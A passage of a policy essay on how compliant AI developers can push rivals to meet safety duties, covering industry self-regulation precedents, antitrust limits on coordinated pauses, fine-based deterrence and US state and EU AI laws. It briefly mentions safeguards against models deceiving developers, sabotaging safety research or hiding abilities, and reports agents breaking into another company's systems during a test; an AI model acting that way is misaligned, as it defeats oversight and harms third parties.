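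The three developers originally wanted federal oversight for their authority too. The plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. Without a law behind it, the authority can't make anyone join, and a member that objects to a penalty can leave. An expelled firm would lose only the value of its membership. To deter a firm in the four-firm example, membership would have to be worth more than $16 million, which is possible if big customers insist on buying from members but unlikely if the authority mostly publishes guidelines.

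### Chemicals and nuclear power

The chemical industry has tried to regulate itself without much power to punish violations. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the US industry's trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to follow codes on matters such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of the chemical industry's self-regulation programme with other chemical firms, using data on about 3,600 plants from 1987 to 1996. They measured each plant's toxic emissions against those of plants of similar size in the same line of business. Dirtier firms were more likely to be members, and after the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain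 without explicit sanctions, because firms can join to improve their reputation and then do little.

But members and non-members may differ in ways unrelated to the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, which covered more than 3,000 plants between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with statistically equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase cancelled roughly four years' progress. The programme did not require members to have outside certification until 2005, after the period either study covers.

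The same two economists found nearly the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they estimated that Responsible Care cut the likelihood of accidents by 69%. A likely reason is that accidents harm a firm's own workers and plant, whereas pollution mostly harms its neighbours. Shared codes may help firms do what is already in their interest. If so, an AI industry body without sanctions might do a lot to stop models from deleting customers' files, but much less to get developers to pay for tests that mainly protect third parties.

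After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran US nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, inspect and grade each plant. INPO keeps the grades from the public, but chief executives hear at private meetings how their plants compare with others. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees credits INPO with a large improvement in how the industry ran its plants. His title refers to the companies' belief that another accident at any plant could put them all out of business.

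Even so, INPO failed for years to fix one of the worst plants, Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. It repeatedly criticised the plant, but the owner, Philadelphia Electric, did little. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's board that the plant was an embarrassment to the industry and that the problem lay with senior management. The company's president and chief executive left in 1988, and the commission let the plant restart in 1989.

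Rees treats the commission as the "gorilla in the closet" that made firms take INPO's warnings seriously. In the Peach Bottom case, INPO diagnosed the problems and put pressure on the board, but the board gave way only when the plant was closed and needed the commission's permission to reopen. This suggests that peer review works best as a supplement to a regulator that can stop a firm from operating. No US agency has that power over frontier AI models in general.

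The comparison may even make peer inspection look easier than it would be for AI developers. In the 1980s most US power companies had a local monopoly, so they could share their mistakes without losing customers to each other. Frontier developers compete for the same customers, and an inspector on loan from a competitor would see plans for the next product.

### Insurance and refusal to deal

If the four developers set up a mutual insurer that paid for all their accident losses and charged each firm for the risk it created, a firm that skipped its tests would bear the whole expected loss, as it would under full liability. It would end up 2 worse off than if it had complied.

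But the firm could leave the mutual and go back to gaining 16. The insurer would also have to send in inspectors to find out which tests each firm had run. It would struggle to set the premium, because too few serious AI accidents have happened to show how often to expect them. And much of the loss in the example comes from the public turning against the industry, which is very hard to insure.

The nuclear companies have an insurer of this kind, and it requires them to belong to INPO. Here too, a public rule makes the private penalty severe. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires every plant owner to carry property insurance, so the companies can't easily leave the insurer, and one that left INPO could put its licence at risk.

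The harshest private measure is to stop doing business with the rival. Developers sometimes do this over commercial disputes. Wired reported in August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its Claude models for breaking the terms of service, though Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety evaluations. Losing chips or rented data centres would be much worse than losing a competitor's chatbot, because it could stop a developer from training or running its models at all. It would easily cost the developer more than $16 million.

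Few developers could cut off a rival's computing power themselves. Google and Microsoft rent computers to other AI companies, but most developers would have to persuade a chip maker or a cloud company to act for them. The supplier would lose revenue, so it would want convincing proof that the rival had skipped its obligations. It should get that proof before acting, because a mistaken cut-off could ruin a firm that had done nothing wrong.

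### What US law lets rivals do together

US antitrust law treats a measure very differently depending on whether one firm takes it alone or several competitors agree on it. The table shows how the law usually applies, though the facts of a case can change the result.

| Measure | One firm acting alone | Competitors acting by agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing details of a new attack on AI models | Lawful | Usually lawful |
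| Refusing to supply a rival | Usually lawful, unless the supplier has a monopoly | May be an illegal boycott |
| Delaying a model | Lawful | May be an illegal limit on output |
| Asking the government to act against a rival | Lawful | Lawful, unless the request is a sham |

The leading case on boycotts is *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941). In the 1930s, the guild wanted to stop cheaper manufacturers from copying its members' dress designs, so the members agreed not to sell to any shop that stocked copies. The guild sent investigators into shops, held hearings and fined members who broke the rules. The Supreme Court ruled against the guild. The justices refused to consider whether copying was harmful enough to justify the boycott, and added that the boycott would have been illegal even if every state had banned copying.

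If three AI developers agree to make a chip supplier drop a fourth for skipping its safety tests, they could be liable even if the fourth did skip the tests and was breaking the law.

Courts have been more lenient about expulsion. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a buying cooperative's expulsion of a member was not automatically illegal unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something that firms needed in order to compete. The more a firm needs membership in the planned standards authority, the more the threat of expulsion will deter it, but the better its case in court will be if it is expelled.

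The members would also have to keep their commercial interests out of the standards body's judgements. In the 1970s, an executive of a leading maker of boiler safety devices held a post in an engineering society that wrote the safety code for boilers. He helped arrange a letter from the society implying that a new competitor's device was unsafe, and his company's sales staff showed it to customers. The Supreme Court held the society liable in 1982, even though the society had gained nothing from the scheme. An AI standards body whose committees consist of staff from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would clearly face a similar danger whenever it judged xAI or Meta.

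A joint appeal to government is much safer. In the 1950s, a group of railroads ran a publicity campaign for laws that would hold back the trucking industry. The Supreme Court ruled in *Noerr* (1961) that antitrust law did not forbid this, even though the railroads wanted to destroy the truckers as competitors. The Court extended this protection, known as the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, to lobbying of executive officials in *Pennington* (1965), and later to appeals to agencies and courts.

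The doctrine has an exception for shams, where a firm uses the government's process itself to harm a competitor and doesn't care about the result. A group of trucking companies lost the protection in 1972 over claims that it had opposed its competitors' licence applications regardless of merit. In 1993, the Supreme Court set a two-part test for lawsuits. To count as a sham, a suit must be so baseless that no reasonable person could expect to win it, and the firm must be using the process itself to harm a competitor. A well-founded suit keeps its protection even if the firm has bad motives.

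Three compliant developers could therefore jointly ask a regulator to act against a fourth that had skipped its tests, and profiting from the result would not make their request illegal. They would lose the protection if they filed one groundless complaint after another to delay the rival's launch. They could also lose it by complaining to a private body instead of a government one. In 1988 the Supreme Court denied protection to a maker of steel electrical conduit that had packed a private standards association's meeting with supporters to keep plastic conduit out of the association's code. The association wasn't a government, even though governments often adopted its code as law. Developers that lobby their own standards authority about a rival would have the same problem.

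### Pausing together

A joint slowdown raises the hardest antitrust questions. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses and tells the others, who also pause related work until they have put precautions in place. In the loosest version, each developer decides for itself whether to stop, and the public puts pressure on those that don't. In other versions, developers sign an agreement, or they appoint a single auditor and promise to pause whenever any of their models fails, or legislators require all of them to test and pause.

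A firm that decides for itself faces little antitrust risk, even if others later do the same. Anthropic's announcement in November 2026 that it would delay training its next model was such a decision. A signed agreement is much riskier, and appointing an auditor doesn't remove the risk, because the firms have still agreed with each other to stop. A legal requirement avoids this risk because each firm is obeying the law rather than an agreement with its competitors.

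Subscribers to AI services are already testing in court whether AI companies can legally coordinate a slowdown. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok. They accuse the companies of agreeing to slow development and so reducing the value of the subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). As evidence, they cite the public replies in which Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis agreed with Amodei on the day he published. They trace the coordination to a statement that leading developers signed in July about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

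The plaintiffs will have to prove that there was an agreement, and publicly praising a rival's essay is not obviously one. They say they object to a private deal between the companies, but not to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption. The Supreme Court draws the same distinction.

Antitrust specialists quoted in Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* disagree about how a court would treat such a deal. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies made trouble for themselves by talking about slowing down, when they could have agreed on safety procedures that delayed releases only as a side effect. David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks the law protects agreements that prevent a catastrophe, because a catastrophe would reduce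 output far more than a delay. A 1978 Supreme Court decision counts against Lawrence's view. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price on the ground that cheap engineering would be dangerous, and the Court held that a group can't defend a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

An agreement can also break the law by setting safety standards too low. Carmakers working together on cleaner exhausts agreed not to do better than the legal minimum, and the European Commission fined them about $1 billion. Firms that match each other's pledges should therefore leave everyone free to do more.

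Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. But by early October, companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

The answers have been discouraging. Senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that asking for regulation and an exemption together "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning trying to keep competitors out. Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, was friendlier. He offered to meet any developer with a concrete concern, and his department has reportedly considered issuing new guidance, according to Mondaq's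 *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

Woodward pointed to 2014 guidance as a possible model, in which the two antitrust agencies explained that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks. By analogy, developers could probably warn each other about a new jailbreak or an attempt to steal weights. It would be legally riskier to discuss release dates, spending on training or what their next models could do. A firm that writes privately to a rival about a missing safety report should therefore ask about the report but not the launch.

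The White House accord might help a little. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and the Center for AI Safety suggests that this clause could be the accord's most important part if it works as the waiver Amodei wanted. It probably doesn't, because the accord isn't a law, and even an agency's formal guidance can't create an exemption that Congress hasn't passed. Companies can learn from guidance what the agency itself is likely to prosecute, and judges may find it persuasive, but subscribers can still sue.

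Existing law partly protects firms that cooperate on safety. Under a statute on cooperative research, companies that notify the government of a joint research venture would pay only actual damages, rather than triple damages, if they lost an antitrust case. They can also ask the Justice Department to state in a business review letter whether it intends to challenge a particular plan. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. He is probably right about shared tests and warnings about attacks, but a joint pause is much closer to what the law forbids.

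Congress and the agencies don't appear to have gone further since. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on 17 November, presents the views of a panel of antitrust experts. Most opposed an exemption, and many wanted guidance, which they discussed as not yet issued.

### Do private rules make public ones less likely?

A firm might want to run a private scheme now while it campaigns for a law. But the scheme could persuade people that they don't need the law.

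*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2019) reports survey experiments on voters, activists and government officials. Some participants learned that companies had adopted a voluntary programme to reduce the environmental harm they caused. Even fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

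This survey was about the environment, and people may react differently to AI. Legislators also respond to accidents, lobbyists and party leaders, as well as public opinion. Still, the result is a problem for anyone who wants both an industry scheme and a law, because a scheme that covers the whole industry is the most useful kind but also weakens demand for a law the most.

The events of 2026 are consistent with this worry but don't prove it. President Trump signed a voluntary accord and no binding rules followed from it, but he had rejected calls for regulation before the companies signed anything. The White House had also told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to reach an industry consensus before the government got involved, according to Asianet Newsable. If officials meant it, a private body could be a step towards a public one. The accord leaves this open, since it mentions possibly turning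 its measures into "laws or regulations" over time.

A firm that wants a law can design its private scheme so that it doesn't become a substitute for one. The scheme could publish a list of the developers that have refused to join and the duties that members have failed to carry out, so that legislators can see what it leaves undone. Its members could commit in the founding document to supporting a law that gives the standards legal force, and set a date on which the scheme ends unless they vote to renew it. These measures make the scheme less comfortable for its members. If the founders of the Standards Authority for Frontier AI adopt none of them, legislators will have some reason to doubt that the founders also want a regulator.

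## What kind of legal enforcement would change a rival's behaviour?

A developer that cares only about profit will obey a safety law if it expects breaking the law to cost at least as much as it gains. The economist Gary Becker built his theory of punishment on this comparison in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Because a lawbreaker may get away with it, Becker looked at the expected penalty, which is the probability of being caught and sanctioned multiplied by the size of the sanction. The law deters a firm when

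*p* × *F* ≥ *G*

where *p* is that probability, *F* is the fine and *G* is the gain from skipping the duty.

In the four-firm example, a firm that skips its tests gains $16 million. If it has a 20% chance of being fined, the fine must be at least $80 million to deter it. If the chance is only 5%, the fine must be at least $320 million.

Becker pointed out that raising a fine costs the public almost nothing, while catching more offenders means paying for more investigators. This suggests that governments should fine firms rarely but heavily. But a 1% chance of being caught would call for a fine of $1.6 billion, which a firm worth $1 billion can't pay, and legislators often cap fines well below what a large company could afford. Once a fine has reached its cap, officials can raise the expected penalty only by catching more offenders.

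### Detection, speed and the power to stop a release

Officials can detect some violations more easily than others. A missing safety report is obvious on launch day, but poor protection of model weights is not. The same fine might therefore persuade a rival to publish its reports without persuading it to protect its weights.

Delay also makes a fine a weaker deterrent. If a firm discounts future money at 10% a year (dividing by 1.1 for each year), an $80 million fine that arrives after three years is worth about $60 million when the firm decides whether to skip the tests. With a 20% chance of being fined, the expected penalty is about $12 million, which is less than the $16 million gain from skipping. By the time the fine arrives, the developer will have replaced the model several times, and any accident the tests might have prevented could already have happened.

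A regulator that can stop a release may not need a large fine. At the invented rate of $10 million a day used earlier, eight days of lost sales cost as much as an $80 million fine, unless customers just wait and buy later. The losses start at once, and the firm also loses the head start that made skipping its obligations attractive. Philadelphia Electric gave in over its Peach Bottom plant only when it needed permission to reopen the plant. But a mistaken order would also cost an innocent firm $10 million a day, so a regulator with this power needs good evidence, and the firm needs a quick way to appeal.

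An official finding could also drive away customers, but a regulator probably can't count on that to make up for a small fine. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that US companies that broke environmental laws lost about as much market value as the legal penalties cost them, with little sign of a further loss from damaged reputation. Skipping a test for biological weapons is like pollution in that most of the potential victims aren't customers.

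### What four laws demand

California's SB 53, the first US law on frontier AI safety, took effect on 1 January 2026, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July, the Springfield Business Journal reported. The table compares these laws with the part of the EU's AI Act that covers the most capable general-purpose models.

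| Law | Main duties | Enforcer | Maximum fine | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a summary of risk assessments by launch; report critical incidents within 15 days | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar duties, but report incidents within 72 hours; file a disclosure statement | State attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 1 January 2027 |
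| Illinois SB 315 | Similar duties to New York's, plus a yearly independent audit | State attorney general | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Test models; assess and reduce systemic risks; protect models from theft; report serious incidents | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

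The state laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of their duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller frontier developer in California must still publish a basic report on each new model and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risks. But the fines apply only to the larger developers, according to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

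The fines are easier to compare when expressed as days or hours of revenue. A fine of 3% of annual turnover is about eleven days' revenue for any firm, but a fixed fine equals less time as a firm's revenue grows. A $1 million fine is about 17 and a half hours' revenue for a developer that only just passes the $500 million threshold, and about 90 seconds' revenue for Google's parent company, Alphabet, which reported revenue of about $350 billion for 2024.

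A single fine of $1 million can't offset a gain of $16 million, even if the firm is certain to pay it. New York and Illinois allow fines of up to $3 million for each later violation, so it would take at least six violations for the fines to reach $16 million if the firm were certain to be caught. If the chance of being caught were 20%, it would take at least 28 for the expected fines to reach that amount. California's statute has no rule for counting violations. If a court counted each day on the market without the required safeguards as a separate violation, the fines would add up quickly, but a firm deciding whether to launch can't be sure that a court would.

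Legislators had considered larger fines. The California Legislature cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million before passing SB 53. New York originally set its maximum fines at $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Even a $30 million fine would have been far too small to deter a firm in the four-firm example, because a 20% chance of paying it has an expected cost of only $6 million.

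The EU's maximum fine, 3% of annual turnover, is large enough to change a rival's behaviour. For a developer that earns $10 million a day, or $3.65 billion a year, the maximum is about $110 million, and a 15% chance of paying it would be enough to outweigh the $16 million gain. This assumes that the European Commission would impose the maximum, but the Act requires fines to be proportionate to the gravity and duration of the breach.

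The Commission can also find out more than the states can. It can fine firms that break the rules intentionally or through negligence, and firms that don't provide information it properly requests, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* also lists, as grounds for a fine, refusing access to a model and failing to take a measure the Commission has requested under Article 93. Those measures can include restricting a model's sale, withdrawing it or recalling it. By contrast, California's statute gives the attorney general no express power to take a model off the market, and neither it nor New York's requires the state to approve a model's safety before release.

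Illinois will rely on auditors to improve detection of violations. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. California and New York have no such requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents and must report any material departure from the law's main duties. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report, under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. An earlier Assembly draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, but the enacted law doesn't.

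Nobody yet knows how quickly the Commission will use its powers over AI models. Under a different law, the Digital Services Act, it opened formal proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, of €120 million, in December 2025. A developer could release several generations of models in those two years. The power to restrict sales could help much sooner, but only if officials use it before finishing a full investigation.

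### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Sam Altman said it was OpenAI's first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, meaning it might help people carry out serious cyberattacks. Fortune (2026) noted that the framework requires the company to put safeguards in place before releasing such a model.

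OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes safeguards against people misusing the model. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords, and used automated monitors to send suspicious traffic to a less capable model. The dispute, however, was about protections against the model itself deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

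The Midas Project, a group that tracks companies' safety policies, alleged that the framework required these misalignment safeguards for any model with a "high" cybersecurity rating and that OpenAI appeared not to have used them. If so, OpenAI may have broken SB 53 by not following its own framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported OpenAI's reply that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had explained this in the safety report it published with the model.

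OpenAI also said the model hadn't shown long-range autonomy in its tests, and that its internal experts agreed. But it acknowledged it had no definitive way to measure this ability and was relying on substitute tests. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't rule out long-range autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped international benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't think the framework was ambiguous.

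OpenAI's defence works only if it is right about both what the framework meant and what the model could do. If the framework required the safeguards for every model with a "high" rating, OpenAI needed them regardless of the model's autonomy. Even on OpenAI's reading, it needed them if the model could work independently for long periods.

Good faith might not be a complete defence either. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement about compliance if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, but this exception doesn't mention a failure to follow the framework. A court could therefore excuse OpenAI for saying it had complied and still fine it for not complying. If the framework is unclear, the court might interpret it against the company that wrote it, as courts often do with contracts, or it might hesitate to punish a company for breaking an unclear rule.

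The Midas Project argued that even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model. That seems the fairest criticism, because OpenAI issued the correction at the same time as the model it excused. The public evidence does not yet prove that OpenAI skipped a duty.

Only California's attorney general can sue for the fine. In February, the office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing state law but couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. In July, after OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during a test, some experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026).

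Even the maximum fine for one violation, $1 million, would have given OpenAI little financial reason to delay the launch. At $10 million a day, sales would cover the fine in less than two and a half hours.

### Rules that a firm writes for itself

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it approaches ten subjects, including dangerous capabilities, security and the use of outside testers, but it sets almost no minimum standards for what the developer must do about them. Companies write the standards that others use to grade them, as The Midas Project complains in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

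Suppose one developer's framework promises six weeks of tests for biological risks and another's promises "appropriate" tests. If each runs tests for a week, the first has broken SB 53 and the second probably hasn't. A compliant firm that campaigns for strict enforcement of the law may therefore expose itself to more fines than its careless rival. It also has a reason to make its framework less specific.

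A developer can change its framework. It must publish a material change and a justification within 30 days, but no official has to approve either. So a rival that pays a fine for breaking a promise can drop the promise before its next launch. The law is unclear on whether a developer may act on a change before publishing it.

A framework can even allow a developer to lower its safeguards because a competitor's are weaker. OpenAI's does so under certain conditions, and a developer that meets those conditions is still following its framework. The California, New York and Illinois definitions of catastrophic risk, however, make no such allowance for competitors' models. They leave out the risk from information that people can find in much the same form elsewhere, such as dangerous instructions in a textbook, but this exception doesn't apply if the other source is a foundation model (a general-purpose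 AI model), such as the one behind a rival's chatbot.

There is a reasonable case for letting firms write the rules. Developers know more about their models than legislators do, and a detailed test written into a statute in 2025 might have been useless by 2026. The duty to publish also stops a firm from quietly ignoring its policy, and it lets legislators compare firms before deciding what to require of all of them. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called SB 53 a low floor but thought this made violating it especially embarrassing.

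Some duties under California's law apply whatever the firm has promised. A large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments before or when it launches a model. A delay like xAI's with Grok 4 would now break the law if the model was above the computing threshold and the developer above the revenue threshold, and anyone could prove the delay by comparing the launch and publication dates. But a developer could meet the deadline by carrying out only a few weak assessments and summarising those.

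The EU's law goes further by requiring developers of the most capable models to test them and reduce serious risks. Because that duty is in the statute, a developer can't remove it by rewriting its own framework. The Commission still has to decide how much testing is enough, and firms will argue about that too. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the state's new office write rules to put it into effect, including further reporting requirements, but doesn't clearly let the office set minimum safeguards.

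### What a competitor can start itself

A compliant firm, like anyone else, can send evidence to a state attorney general, but the attorney general doesn't have to act on it or reply. California, New York and Illinois also provide for a channel for the public to report critical safety incidents, but a skipped test doesn't count as one. The definition covers events such as a theft of model weights that leads to injury, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that greatly increases the risk of a catastrophe.

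The EU's AI Act gives companies that build AI systems on general-purpose models a formal right to complain about those models. A developer that only sells a competing model doesn't have this right, though it can write to the Commission. Many businesses that use the rival's model do have it, but they may not want to upset their supplier.

Suing over a breach of the state laws themselves is harder. Under California's SB 53, only the attorney general can recover the fines. New York's law creates no private right of action, so individuals and companies can't use it to sue. An earlier version of the Illinois bill included the same rule, and the enacted law also leaves enforcement to the attorney general. But the California and New York laws both preserve people's rights under other laws, so a competitor may be able to sue under one of those.

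A compliant firm could sue a rival under the Lanham Act, the federal law on false advertising, if the rival's advertising misrepresents its product in a way that matters to buyers and causes the firm to lose sales or damages its reputation. In *POM Wonderful v. Coca-Cola* (2014), a pomegranate juice maker sued Coca-Cola over a drink labelled "pomegranate blueberry" that contained 0.3% pomegranate juice. The Supreme Court let the case proceed even though a government agency regulated juice labels and private companies couldn't enforce its rules. The justices reasoned that competitors often learn about misleading marketing sooner than officials do.

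A developer could face a similar claim if it falsely tells business customers that it has tested a model for dangerous capabilities. Saying nothing about testing probably wouldn't support a claim, and a vague boast about taking safety seriously wouldn't either. The suit could also take too long. POM sued in 2008, and a jury found for Coca-Cola in 2016.

California's unfair-competition law covers more conduct, letting a business sue over almost any unlawful practice that has cost it money or property. In 2013 a state appeals court allowed a lawyer who helped people clear their criminal records to sue a competitor he accused of practising law without a licence. He said he had to cut his prices to compete. A developer that has lost sales to a rival that skipped its tests could make much the same argument.

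The rival would answer that the legislature left enforcement of SB 53 to the attorney general. But in *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court allowed customers to sue under the unfair-competition law for breaches of a federal banking law, even though Congress had repealed their right to sue under the banking law itself. The same reasoning might apply to SB 53, but the question is open. A competitor that won couldn't recover its lost profits under the unfair-competition law. It could ask for an injunction, a court order that might require the rival to follow its own safety framework, which would be more useful for safety than a payment.

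In Germany, competitors can seek an injunction against a firm that breaks a law regulating market conduct partly for the benefit of consumers or other businesses. In a clear case, a court can issue a preliminary injunction within weeks, and it can fine the firm up to €250,000 for each breach of the injunction.

It isn't clear whether a competitor could use this route to enforce the AI Act. The EU's highest court ruled in 2024, in a dispute between two pharmacists over health data, that the data protection regulation didn't prevent a competitor from suing under national law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then ruled for the competitor in 2025, after about seven years of litigation. But the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models, so a rival sued under those rules would have a good argument that a German court should leave the matter to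 the Commission.

### Evidence from an interested party

A competitor needs evidence whichever route it chooses, but the laws keep much of it secret. Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security. In California, New York and Illinois, reports of safety incidents and of risks from models used inside the company are exempt from public records laws.

The rival's employees know more, and California protects staff who work on safety risks when they report a violation to the attorney general. If one of them moves to a competitor, federal law also protects that person from being sued for confidentially giving a trade secret to an official to report a suspected violation. This protection doesn't cover giving the secret to the new employer, so the competitor should avoid collecting the evidence itself and tell the recruit to speak to a lawyer or an official.

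A US lawsuit can force the rival to hand over internal documents, though the judge may let only the suing developer's lawyers see the most sensitive ones. The rival can demand documents in return, so a developer that sues over missing tests should expect the rival's lawyers to look for gaps in its own testing.

Officials have good reason to be wary of a competitor's complaint, because the complainant profits if the rival is delayed and may unknowingly choose the least favourable reading of an unclear promise. A complaint is more useful if officials can check it without trusting the sender. It could quote the promise in full, give the launch date, and include test questions that officials can put to the released model. It should also include any evidence in the rival's favour. Dangerous answers from the model don't prove that its developer skipped the tests, but they give officials a reason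 to ask the developer for its test results.

### Rivals abroad and open weights

A law can apply to developers based outside the jurisdiction. The EU's AI Act covers foreign developers that place models on the EU market, and New York's law covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. Collecting a fine from a foreign developer is harder, because courts generally don't enforce other countries' penalties. If the developer has no offices, money or paying customers in the jurisdiction, even an enormous fine has little effect.

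The size thresholds also leave out some developers. DeepSeek reported training V3, the model from which it developed v3.2, on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text), using 37 billion of the model's parameters for each token. The usual estimate for this kind of training is six operations per parameter per token, which gives a total of about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold in the US state laws. Later training added to the total for v3.2, but probably not nearly enough to reach the threshold.

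In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, after the company claimed that it didn't operate in Italy and wasn't subject to European law. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores, but people in Italy could still download DeepSeek's model weights and run them on their own computers.

When a model's weights are open, the business that sells access to it may also not be its developer. California's main duties apply to whoever trained the model, so a US cloud company doesn't take them on merely by running a foreign developer's open-weight model. Legislators could require such companies to offer only tested models. That would protect their customers but wouldn't stop a determined attacker from running a downloaded copy.

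### Which duties can depend on market access

A government has more power over a foreign developer that wants to sell to it or its citizens. New York and Illinois will use a simple form of this power from January 2027, when large developers will need a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there. The statement mostly gives the developer's name, addresses, owners and contacts, and doesn't show that the developer has tested anything. New York's specific penalty for not filing one is $1,000 a day, which a firm earning $10 million a day takes in about every nine seconds, though the state can also impose other penalties.

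A government could attach more demanding duties to market access, but this works much better for some duties than for others.

| Duty | Can access to the market depend on it? |
|---|---|
| Publish test results before launch | Yes. Officials can see whether the report exists and ask for proof |
| Let an independent evaluator test the model | Yes. The evaluator can confirm that it had access |
| Keep filters running on a model the developer hosts | Yes. Officials can test the service and suspend it |
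| Protect weights from theft | Partly. An auditor can inspect the security, but it may weaken afterwards |
| Keep filters on an open-weight model | No, once people have downloaded it. Users can remove them |
| Test or control a model used only inside the company | Only indirectly. Officials could block the developer's other products |

The threat also has to outweigh what the developer gains by skipping the duty everywhere. If skipping is worth $16 million worldwide and a country brings in only $10 million in profit, the developer would rather leave that country than comply. The EU market is large enough that most developers would hesitate to leave, but some have still withheld products there. In 2024, Meta said it would not release its multimodal Llama models (which handle images as well as text) in the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. That dispute was mainly about data protection,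 but a developer could respond to a safety rule the same way.

Rules on internal use are harder to enforce, because a developer that uses an untested model to speed up its own research isn't selling anything that officials could block. California requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from internal use. They must do this every three months unless they choose another reasonable schedule.

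## What happened when compliant firms in other industries sought enforcement?

Chemical makers and nuclear plant owners mostly tried to police themselves. Licensed fishing companies, US exporters and large trucking firms asked governments to bind their rivals, and all three groups eventually got much of what they asked for. Illegal fishing then fell by about 90%, and some bribery moved to companies from other countries, but truck crashes did not fall.

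These three campaigns are a biased sample, because researchers can only measure the effects of rules that exist, and campaigns that officials ignored leave very little to study. So the cases are better evidence of what enforcement does than of how often firms get it.

### Illegal fishing in the Southern Ocean

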